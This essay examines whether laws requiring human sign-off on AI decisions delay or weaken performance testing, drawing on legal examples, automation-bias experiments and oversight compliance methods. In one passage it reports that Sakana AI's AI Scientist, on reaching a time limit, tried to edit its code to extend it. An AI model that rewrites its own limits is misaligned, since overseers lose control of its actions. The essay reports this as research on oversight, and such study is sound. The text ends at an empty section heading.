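# Does requiring human sign-off delay substantive AI safety standards?

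## The claim, and three ways a review rule could displace a performance rule

Many laws on artificial intelligence require a person to be involved before a computer's output affects somebody's life. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The Canadian government requires its agencies to leave the final decision to a human when a system's likely impact is high. In Washington State, public agencies may use facial recognition for important decisions only if a person reviews the result. The reasoning is that software makes mistakes and handles unusual circumstances badly, and a person might catch the mistake or notice the circumstance.

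Critics think that lawmakers who require a human reviewer may believe they have dealt with the risk, and then demand little of the software itself, or demand it years late. Firms have some reason to encourage this, since a reviewer can be cheaper than a validation study. Defenders answer that review rules and performance rules work side by side, or that a reviewer protects people while nobody yet knows how to test the software. Deciding who is right requires working out what lawmakers would have done without a review rule, which is harder than judging whether reviewers are good at their job.

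### Two rules for one loan model

Take a bank whose model estimates, for each loan applicant, the probability of default, and refuses everyone above 8 percent.

A *human sign-off rule* is a legal requirement that a person review, approve or be able to overturn an AI system's output before or after it takes effect. For this bank, the rule might be that a loan officer must read the file and confirm the refusal before a refusal letter goes out.

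A *performance requirement* is a binding demand on the system itself, such as a tested error rate, a robustness test or a validation study, with consequences for failure. The bank might have to compare predicted with actual defaults every year, on loans not used to build the model, and stop using the model if the gap exceeds a set margin for any age group.

These rules catch different errors. The officer, who sees one file at a time, can spot that an applicant's missed payments all date from a hospital stay, but she can't tell from any single file that the model overstates the risk of everyone under 25. The annual test will detect that pattern but miss the hospital stay.

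Sign-off rules also differ in the causal role they give a person, which is how Baum and Laux (2026) sort them in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A bank officer who must confirm every loan refusal is a "gate", because the bank cannot issue a decision without her. A supervisor who watches refusals go out automatically, and can halt or change them, is a "switch". Review on appeal comes later, after a refused applicant complains. It puts the burden on the applicant, who has already lost the loan and may not know that she can complain.

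Baum and Laux point out that a gate, which sounds like the strictest of these arrangements, provides no oversight if the person clicks "approve" on every case. A well-prepared supervisor with a switch may protect people better. They see the same contrast in European law. Article 22 of the GDPR is worded around whether a human took part in the decision, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. A gate's legal effect still matters a great deal here, because it lets a firm describe the decision as a human one.

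### Substitute or complement

A sign-off rule is a *substitute* if it weakens, delays or prevents a performance requirement. It is a *complement* if it leaves the performance requirement intact, or makes it stronger or earlier. Both definitions compare the performance requirement with what it would have been, and when it would have arrived, without the sign-off rule.

Suppose legislators would have imposed the annual test on the bank from 2027, but because they have required officers to confirm refusals, they impose it from 2030 instead. The sign-off rule is then a substitute, even though both rules are in force by 2031 and appear complementary. It is just as easy to see a substitute where there is none. A statute that requires a reviewer but no test is weak evidence of displacement by itself, because legislators may never have had the votes or the expertise to require a test, even without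 the reviewer.

Under these definitions, a sign-off rule might be a substitute on timing and a complement on strength, because the performance requirement could come later but be stronger if legislators used the extra years to learn something. It is best to report both effects and not force a verdict. The alternative to a sign-off rule is also sometimes a ban. If legislators would otherwise have forbidden the loan model outright, the sign-off rule allowed the bank to use it, which is a serious effect but different from displacing a test.

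### Three routes

A *scope exemption* is a clause that excludes human-reviewed systems from a law that would have imposed a performance requirement on them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes the result as regulatory arbitrage, in which developers keep a human in the process to avoid costlier regulation. Its main example is the 21st Century Cures Act, an American statute of 2016. Under the act, software that supports a health professional's decision, and lets that professional review the basis for its recommendation, will often not count as a medical device, so its maker avoids the Food and Drug Administration's premarket process. When Duke University developed Sepsis Watch, which alerts hospital staff to sepsis, the team worked with regulators to make sure that it qualified as decision support. The equivalent for the bank would be a law that requires annual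 tests of "automated" credit decisions and defines those as decisions that no human confirms. The bank could then avoid the tests by hiring an officer to confirm each decision.

This route is the easiest to document because the exemption is written into the statute, though lawyers can still disagree about its scope. Crootof and colleagues report that some scholars read "solely" in the GDPR as letting a firm escape the rule with even nominal human involvement, while guidance from Europe's data protection authorities rules out a "token gesture".

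In an *offset*, the law still covers the system, but an assessor accepts human review in place of better measured performance. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) notes that under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as functioning correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control, so the pilot's presence makes up for the autopilot's limits in the assessment. Yet people are bad at taking over in an emergency at the last minute, and Elish observes that no certification covers failures in the interaction between crew and automation. She attributes the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, with all 228 people on board, mainly to such failures. Nobody knows what the standard would have been if airliners had never carried pilots, so the example shows how an offset works but not that it displaced a performance rule.

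Offsets can also arise from how performance is measured. An article on AIhub argues that human operators continuously do the corrective work that prevents most failures, and that the AI then gets credit for the resulting reliability. If the bank reports the error rate of its final decisions, after officers have fixed the worst refusals, the model will look better than it is.

*Postponement* means that a performance requirement arrives later because a sign-off rule has reduced the pressure for it or used up the effort needed to draft it. For example, a scandal over refused loans might give legislators one session in which to pass something. They can write "an officer must confirm every refusal" in an afternoon. The annual test needs an error measure, a margin, a list of groups to compare and an agency to check the results, so they leave it for the next bill, and by then the public has lost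 interest. Postponement is easy to claim but hard to prove, because the statute doesn't record why the test was left out. The evidence has to come from drafting histories or from comparison with places that took another path.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes the most systematic version of the critics' argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He collected 41 documents that require human oversight of public-sector algorithms or give guidance on it. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are official guidance, and ten concern two controversial American applications: risk scores in criminal justice and a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. He found them by searching for recent legislation, academic articles, news stories and vendors' manuals, so the collection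 is broad but not a random sample.

He sorted the documents by what they emphasise. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Seven call for human input to be "meaningful", which seems to mean that the reviewer can overrule the system, understands how it works and does not rely on it too much. None of those seven sets a standard for judging whether a reviewer meets these conditions.

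Green begins his argument by identifying an assumption throughout the collection that people can oversee algorithms. The documents invoke rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that oversight advances either. When they mention research on how people work with algorithms, it is usually to raise concerns about over-reliance.

His next premise is that the assumption is mostly false. Reviewers are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, and when they do overrule an algorithm they often pick the wrong cases. (He acknowledges a study in which Allegheny County's staff managed to override many of their tool's errors.)

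From there he argues that oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. His best example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the scores at sentencing if they used their own discretion, and required a list of known concerns to accompany each score. Green thinks that if the court doubted the tool's accuracy, it should have examined the accuracy or kept the scores from judges until they improved. The court also upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But the score has no purpose unless it can alter sentences, and if it does alter them, the concern about its accuracy returns.

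In the last step, blame shifts to the people who review an algorithm's output. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm for sorting job seekers but, when people objected, called it a "second opinion" for staff to review. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline, but in Green's telling, the people who had bought and sold the system were not held accountable.

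Elish had already named this pattern the *moral crumple zone*, her term for a human operator who bears the moral and legal responsibility for the failure of an automated system over which he or she had limited control. A car's crumple zone absorbs impact to protect the driver, whereas the operator absorbs blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. A valve had jammed open, the control room gave no direct reading of a crucial water level, and operators who misread the situation shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error. Another case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software had misclassified her, and the vehicle's built-in automatic braking was always off in self-driving mode. The local police chief said soon afterwards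 that Uber was probably not at fault, and he did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

Elish does not think this always happens. In the 1980s a software fault caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and the press covered the case only after months of inquiry.

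Blaming the operator affects performance requirements mainly by postponing them, because fewer people then press for a better machine. Crootof and colleagues describe two accidents with different outcomes. Headlines blamed the operators for Three Mile Island, but the accident still changed how the nuclear industry understood the risks of people and machines working together. After the destroyer USS *John McCain* collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide. It then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the navigation system whose confusing controls had contributed to the collision, though it later moved to replace the touchscreen throttles with physical ones. Blaming the operator can therefore be followed by substantial reform of the machine or by very little.

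#### How much of this is about displacement

Green's argument involves displacement only in its claim about legitimation. Legislators could still insist on a good model even if reviewers were hopeless, and the wrong person could be blamed even under a strict testing regime. To show displacement, the critics need evidence that the presence of a reviewer led somebody to demand less of the system.

*Loomis* comes closest, because the judges' written reasons tie permission to use the tool to judicial discretion. Green's survey fits the critics' claim less well. He notes that several of the policies that require oversight also require agencies or vendors to assess accuracy and fairness in advance, including Canada's directive, Washington State's law and the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act. The two requirements appear to complement each other. But he also finds that the policies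 contain few outright bans, do not address whether a given kind of decision suits an algorithm at all, and never require a trial of people using the system before it goes live. He attributes these gaps "in large part" to the assumption that oversight works.

That is plausible, particularly for the trials, since someone who takes the reviewer's competence for granted has no reason to test it. But this is an inference from what the documents leave out. Green does not compare governments with and without sign-off rules, or trace a draft that lost its testing clause when a review requirement was added. Legislators might have skipped the trials because they are expensive or because nobody asked for them. His evidence therefore gives some support to the idea that sign-off rules displace tests of the person and the model together, but much less that they displace tests of the model alone.

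#### His alternative

Green's proposal, *institutional oversight*, does not remove the reviewers. It requires an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, and the public or a democratically accountable body to approve the justification. Green would ban some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the tool. For other uses, the agency would weigh how much individual judgment the decision needs against how trustworthy the algorithm is. He thinks establishing trustworthiness requires rigorous, transparent tests of accuracy and fairness, with stricter tests where the stakes are higher. If a decision needs much individual judgment and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should make the decision without it.

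If a person and an algorithm will decide together, the agency would also have to show by experiment that the pairing improves decisions. The experiments would start with lay volunteers and move on to practitioners, and monitoring would continue after launch. He cites Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a model for the approval stage, because city departments there need the council's consent before they use a surveillance technology. Under such a scheme, a public lender that has an officer confirm each refusal would have to show that this review improves the refusal decisions.

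### Reasons to want a reviewer anyway

Green judges reviewers largely by results, but many people think other things matter too. Crootof and colleagues list a range of roles a human might play, including correcting errors, protecting dignity, supplying a justification, being accountable, and slowing things down. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, the legal principle that entitles people to fair procedures when the state acts against them. They intend this right to complement regulation of systems as a whole. A review in the legal journal Jotwell makes a moral case that doesn't depend on how many errors the reviewer catches. It argues that powerful bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead with someone who can feel what prison or the loss of benefits would mean.

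A more statistical version of the same concern is that a model that is accurate on average can still fail people who do not resemble its data. *Right to Be an Exception* proposes that individuals have a right to be treated as such exceptions. In one such case, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost federal housing assistance as a result. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

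Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells Taylor's story and reaches the opposite conclusion. He considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision and finds none sufficient: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider social effects. In most cases he would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would cover due process, privacy and equality. (A model is calibrated, in the ordinary statistical sense, if about 8 percent of the borrowers to whom it gives an 8 percent risk of default do default.) Such a right would set a performance requirement instead of requiring a human reviewer. As an example of the harm that preferring human judgment can do, Huq cites Flint, Michigan. In 2018, under pressure from residents,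 the city gave up a machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgment, which found far fewer. *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), in The Regulatory Review, develops a worry in Huq's argument that, if machines can still improve, a right to a human decision might block the improvement.

Huq's objection weakens the dignity argument less than the accuracy argument, at least for decisions such as Taylor's. But the dignity argument does not answer the critics' charge, because the statute that grants a hearing can be the reason nobody tested the model, even if the hearing is worth having for its own sake. Anyone who values the hearing then has to decide how much error from an untested model they would accept to keep it. The argument supports an appeal heard by someone who really listens, but gives little support to having an officer confirm four hundred refusals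 a day.

Another defence is that a reviewer displaces nothing if nobody yet knows how to measure a system's performance, because the realistic alternative is no protection at all. This is most persuasive for new technology. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied AI agents, systems that plan and carry out their own steps towards a goal, in a computational biology laboratory. They strongly criticise the habit of treating users as the safety mechanism, but still conclude that human oversight "will always be necessary", because agents fail when turning goals into plans and plans into actions. They cite the AI Scientist, a research agent from the company Sakana AI, which reached a time limit on its experiments during testing and tried to edit the code to extend it. A test written beforehand might easily have missed this behaviour.

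Immature measurement is also a problem for the reviewer. Baum and Laux observe that there is no ground truth for "safe enough" when explaining why it is so hard to specify how much risk a human overseer must remove. Passi and Singh say effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, observation, control and timely intervention. They find that users of current agents struggle with the first three, without which timely intervention means little. They add that very reliable agents can be harder to supervise, since people grow complacent. The defence from timing is also much weaker where measurement is long established and inexpensive, as in lending, where a bank finds out whether its borrowers repay.

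Human reviewers might even bring a performance requirement forward by producing the data it needs. A lender normally never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but it can learn this in the cases where an officer chooses to overturn a refusal and the bank makes the loan. Appeals produce a more skewed record, because they come from people with the time and confidence to complain. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents successfully contesting low grades that were correct, so that the appeals add errors. The essay proposes that reviews examine the tool's overall performance and capacity to improve, as well as single cases. Green likewise wants agencies to track overrides and check them for racial disparities. A plain sign-off rule requires none of this, so a bank can comply for years without recording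 how often its officers disagreed with the model or what happened to the borrowers in those cases.

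## How many errors human reviewers catch

The harm done by replacing a lending model's annual test with a loan officer's signature depends on how many wrongful refusals the model makes and what share of them officers catch. If officers caught nearly all of them, legislators could require the signature and drop the test with little harm to borrowers, even though the model would be no better. If officers catch only a minority, most of the wrongful refusals will still reach borrowers.

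### Why review can add errors

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets a share *e* of them wrong. A reviewer then looks at every case. She corrects a share *c* of the system's errors, but she also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the decisions it got right. The number of errors left is

10,000 × [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f]

The first term in the brackets covers the system's errors that the reviewer missed, and the second covers the new errors the reviewer introduced. For example, a reviewer with c = 40% and f = 1% fixes two errors in five and turns one correct decision in a hundred into an error.

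| System's error rate (e) | Errors before review | Corrected | Introduced | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 90 | 690 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 98 | 218 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 99 | 159 |

The reviewer cuts errors from 500 to 395 when the system has a 5 percent error rate, but raises them from 200 to 218 when the rate is 2 percent. Her skill is the same in both cases, but with the more accurate system she has fewer errors to fix and more correct decisions she might wrongly change.

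Review reduces errors when e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f is smaller than e, which simplifies to

e·c > (1 − e)·f

She helps only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. This happens when the system's error rate, e, is above f/(c + f), or about 2.4 percent for this reviewer. If she overrode decisions at random, c would equal f, and she would help only if the system were wrong more than half the time.

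Review can still be worthwhile when a reviewer fails this test, if the errors she fixes matter more than the ones she makes. With the 2 percent system she fixes 80 errors and makes 98, so fixing one must do at least 1.23 times as much good as making one does harm. That may well be true for an officer who reviews only refusals. Her corrections spare people a wrongful refusal, while her mistakes give loans to people who default, and a legislator could reasonably care more about preventing wrongful refusals.

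A regulator can't tell whether review reduces errors by measuring only the reviewer or only the system, because the effect depends on both the reviewer's performance and the system's error rate, e. This is a problem for the argument that reviewers protect people while nobody knows how to test the software, since if e is unknown, so is the effect of review. The argument still holds where there is good reason to think the system is bad, because a rough guess that e is around 20 percent would be enough to justify this reviewer.

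Suppose an annual test would have made the bank cut its error rate from 5 percent to 2 percent, but legislators require review instead. If officers wrongly change 1 percent of correct decisions (f), they would have to catch 79 percent of the errors to match the test. If they catch 40 percent, 395 errors would remain per 10,000 decisions, compared with 200 under the test.

### Reviewers against the machine alone

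*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing an AI's advice. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

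That average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 where people were the more accurate of the two, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the AI was 73 percent accurate on several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI's help, so the AI alone would have done better. They classified pictures of birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with help.

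The AI's error rate was 27 percent in both tasks, so the difference in results came from the people. In the bird task, they cut the error rate to 10 percent, which means they corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's mistakes. In the hotel review task, they raised it to 31 percent, so they must have overturned at least 5 percent of the AI's correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

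These experiments suggest that a human reviewer improves accuracy most when she is already more accurate than the machine. This weakens the case for replacing a performance requirement with review, because a requirement that the machine be at least as accurate as a person would exclude a less accurate machine, while a sign-off rule would allow it. When the machine is more accurate, review has to be justified by something other than the total number of errors, such as dignity or the chance to hear an unusual case.

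Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, the kind that writes text or code, and used AI agents to search for papers and extract the data. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, the pattern is much the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trail the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results could be used for the second figure, because most experimenters never measured how the AI did by itself. Legislators need that comparison if the alternative to review is letting the system decide. In both analyses, results also varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any one workplace.

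### Errors that look fine

Reviewers miss errors partly through automation bias. Psychologists divide it into errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where someone follows its bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both from aviation and similar settings, and of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis, though the size of the bias seems to vary by task, interface and accountability. If a bank sends only refusals to its officers, it has no safeguard against errors of omission, because nobody looks at the loans that the model wrongly approved.

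Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers complete six short Python tasks each with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a silent defect, such as a failure on an unusual input. Although the researchers told participants beforehand that the check covered only basic functions, participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. That is 39 percent, almost exactly the 40 percent in the worked example.

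The reviewers were usually confident even when they missed the defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative, averaging 4.1 for the defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. Self-described beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

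The catch rate also depended on the defect, ranging from 8 percent in one task to 75 percent in another. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found similar variation in a much larger experiment. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Workers caught 82 percent of mistyped numbers and about 77 percent of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counted. In one table, 79 percent of workers wrongly rejected a suggestion that was correct for a technical reason few of them knew.

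A reviewer's *c* and *f* therefore vary with the kind of error, and errors that demand expertise are harder to catch. Beck and colleagues also found that *c* and *f* tend to rise together. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. When workers had to type in the right value for each suggestion they rejected, they rejected fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect, and their accuracy barely changed (68 percent, against 66 percent without the requirement). A bonus for the most accurate tenth had no clear effect, though at £0.75 it may have been too small to matter.

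Professionals make these mistakes as well. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented patient cases and could consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, one group saw error-free suggestions, while the other saw suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. AI-Rx, a physician's newsletter, reports that the first group's diagnostic scores averaged 84.9 percent and the second group's averaged 14 points lower. The course evidently did not prevent the problem, though it may have reduced it somewhat, since the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

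An AI's advice can still mislead experts who commit to their own view before seeing it. In the experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. Across 560 assessments, the advice moved them across an important threshold, 25 percent, 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 introduced one. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the experts' estimates in those cases less accurate.

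#### Does better software make worse reviewers?

The worked example held the catch rate *c* fixed while the error rate *e* changed, which may overstate how many errors review catches. Lyell and Coiera's review of the research, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If the reviewer's catch rate fell from 40 to 20 percent as the system's error rate fell from 5 to 2 percent, she would leave 258 errors instead of 218.

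A small result from Dissanayake and colleagues points the same way. Programmers who had just seen the agent visibly fail caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the next task, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Beck and colleagues, however, found that making the first three suggestions all correct or all incorrect had no noticeable effect on how people handled the next seven.

These experiments probably can't settle how many errors reviewers catch in practice, because so many of the items reviewed contained errors. Four of the six programming tasks began with a defect, and four of the seven emissions figures that counted towards the results were wrong. A loan officer whose model errs in one file out of fifty encounters errors much less often, and could easily catch a smaller share of them.

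The share of errors that reviewers catch could also fall over the years. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who supervise AI agents gradually lose the skills that supervision requires, and that constant requests for permission produce "approval fatigue". Their position paper draws on other people's studies and doesn't measure how fast this happens. They would keep human reviewers, and they think developers should treat reviewers' needs as seriously as the agent's abilities.

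### Where reviewers did better

The bird classifiers show that review can work very well, and several other studies help explain when. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet made a choice, usually received advice from an "AI" or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Rejecting correct advice was more common than following wrong advice.

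That second mistake can be as deadly as the first. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' results, but concede they can't prove it. A simpler explanation, which fits the findings of Vaccaro and colleagues, is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent correct in the practice round, against 52 percent for the public. The public also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets did.

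In the same experiment, the researchers described some sources of advice as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the tested sources (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6 percent), while the public hardly distinguished between them. Good reviewers, then, adjust their trust to what they know about a system's reliability. The researchers only had to label a source as tested, but in a bank somebody would have to do the testing. A performance requirement could therefore improve human review, which is one way the two rules could complement each other.

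Reviewers may also catch more errors when they have a stake in the work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none had experts doing tasks that fitted their jobs, whereas many of the nine used online workers who did not know the subject and had an incentive to hurry. This is encouraging for sign-off rules, which usually put professionals in charge. But even very experienced radiologists in a study described in *Augmentation or erosion?* rated far fewer mammograms correctly when the suggestion they saw was wrong.

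The time reviewers have for each check may also affect how many errors they catch. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the figures don't prove that slower checking catches more errors. Still, an officer who has to confirm 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each.

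### Overseers and discriminatory advice

Legislators often want human oversight to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

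The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who did sums against the clock, as a stand-in for job performance, and played a game in which they could repay or keep money that someone had lent them. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used neither, which lowered accuracy from about 91 percent to about 85.

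Each professional chose between two applicants twelve times, and earned money according to how an applicant they chose had performed. Some decided alone, some with advice from a fair model, and some with advice from a generic one. The researchers told people with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the discriminatory model participants tended to favour men. The fair model did not remove bias by nationality, because participants' own preferences still influenced decisions. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians tended to prefer Italians.

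Gaudeul and colleagues don't attribute this to automation bias. Participants ignored much of the advice, choosing the model's preferred applicant only about 55 percent of the time even when that applicant was two grades ahead. Most would have earned more by always following the model. The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgment. The discriminatory model still shifted the professionals' choices.

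Changing the model changed the outcome for women, and having a professional in charge did not cancel the model's bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), summarising the study for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This is fairly strong evidence for regulating the model if a legislator must choose between that and regulating the reviewer, though the bias by nationality shows that regulating the model alone would still have left considerable bias in place.

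A real overseer may know something about an applicant that the model doesn't, such as a hospital stay that explains a run of missed payments. The experiment deliberately removed this advantage by giving the models and the professionals the same facts about each applicant. In interviews afterwards, participants said they added value by judging an applicant's particular situation. They also complained that they never learn whether their decisions turn out well, and asked for guidance on when to override.

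### Testing an oversight duty

Since reviewers vary so much, a law that requires effective oversight needs a way to check whether a given bank has it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. Under this definition, a bank would have to show that its oversight reduces harm, not just that an officer is present.

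Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two approaches. In one, an auditor uses a checklist to ask whether the bank has trained its officers, warned them about over-reliance and given them a way to stop the system. This is cheap, but a bank could meet every item on the list while its officers miss most of the errors. The programmers who missed 61 percent of silent defects had received a warning, and the physicians misled by ChatGPT had received 20 hours of training.

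The alternative is to run an experiment that counts how many bad outputs overseers notice and rightly override in a set period. Langer and colleagues point out that such experiments require specialists in human behaviour research, and that findings from one setting may not apply to another. For example, supervising a driverless car requires sustained attention, while reviewing job applications may require training in ethics.

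An experiment also has to be large. Suppose the bank gives its officers 500 old files, 25 of which contain a known error, and they catch 10 of the errors. The best estimate of *c* is 40 percent, but with the usual margin of error it could be anywhere from about 20 to 60 percent. That range is too wide to show whether review helps when the model's error rate is near the break-even point.

Sometimes nobody knows the right answers either. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a similar obstacle to enforcing the Act's provision that overseers should be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Proving that an overseer was biased requires knowing what she would have decided without the bias, which is difficult or impossible for many decisions. A bank's files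 on past borrowers solve only part of this problem, because they leave out the people it refused.

By contrast, Langer and colleagues say that auditors could check the accuracy of a system's outputs with ordinary standards and thresholds. If they are right, legislators who replace a performance requirement with an oversight duty give up the obligation that is easier to enforce. They also warn that until there are concrete standards for oversight, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant".

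They suggest a compromise in which auditors start with a checklist and call for an experiment only when the results are unclear. Somebody would still have to decide how often to repeat the experiment. An officer's score on last year's errors could be badly out of date if the bank has since updated its model, because the new version may make different kinds of error. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught 82 percent of one kind of error and 31 percent of another.

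## US clinical decision support: review by a clinician removes device regulation

*Clinical decision support* is software that helps doctors and nurses make decisions about patients, from allergy warnings to predictions of heart attacks. Section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2016, excludes some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not apply its device rules to it.

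### What the exemption removes

Software has to meet four conditions to qualify, which the FDA explains in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
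3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

The first condition keeps software that reads mammograms or eye scans under device regulation. The last condition makes this an exemption for human review, but a loose one, because it only concerns whether the maker intends the software to make review possible. It does not require a doctor to review a particular recommendation or a hospital to record whether she did, so it is less strict than the rule that a loan officer must confirm every refusal.

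A maker whose software qualifies does not have to meet the FDA's device requirements before or after sale, according to the law firm Haynes Boone in *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Before sale, those requirements can include FDA clearance or approval, for which the maker must submit evidence that the product works. After sale, they include reporting deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. Some low-risk devices need no premarket review anyway, so losing device status doesn't always remove a testing requirement.

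Congress allowed the health secretary to bring a type of exempt software back under the device rules after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But the government has to find the danger itself, without test results that the software's maker was required to submit.

Accuracy has almost no bearing on whether a tool qualifies for the exemption. The FDA recommends that makers meet the review condition by describing their data and validation results in plain language, though they may use another approach. It sets no minimum result, so a less accurate tool with a fuller description could qualify when a more accurate one doesn't. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It remains a device because its maker doesn't tell doctors enough about the inputs, the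 data or the reasons for each recommendation.

### How the FDA has read the conditions

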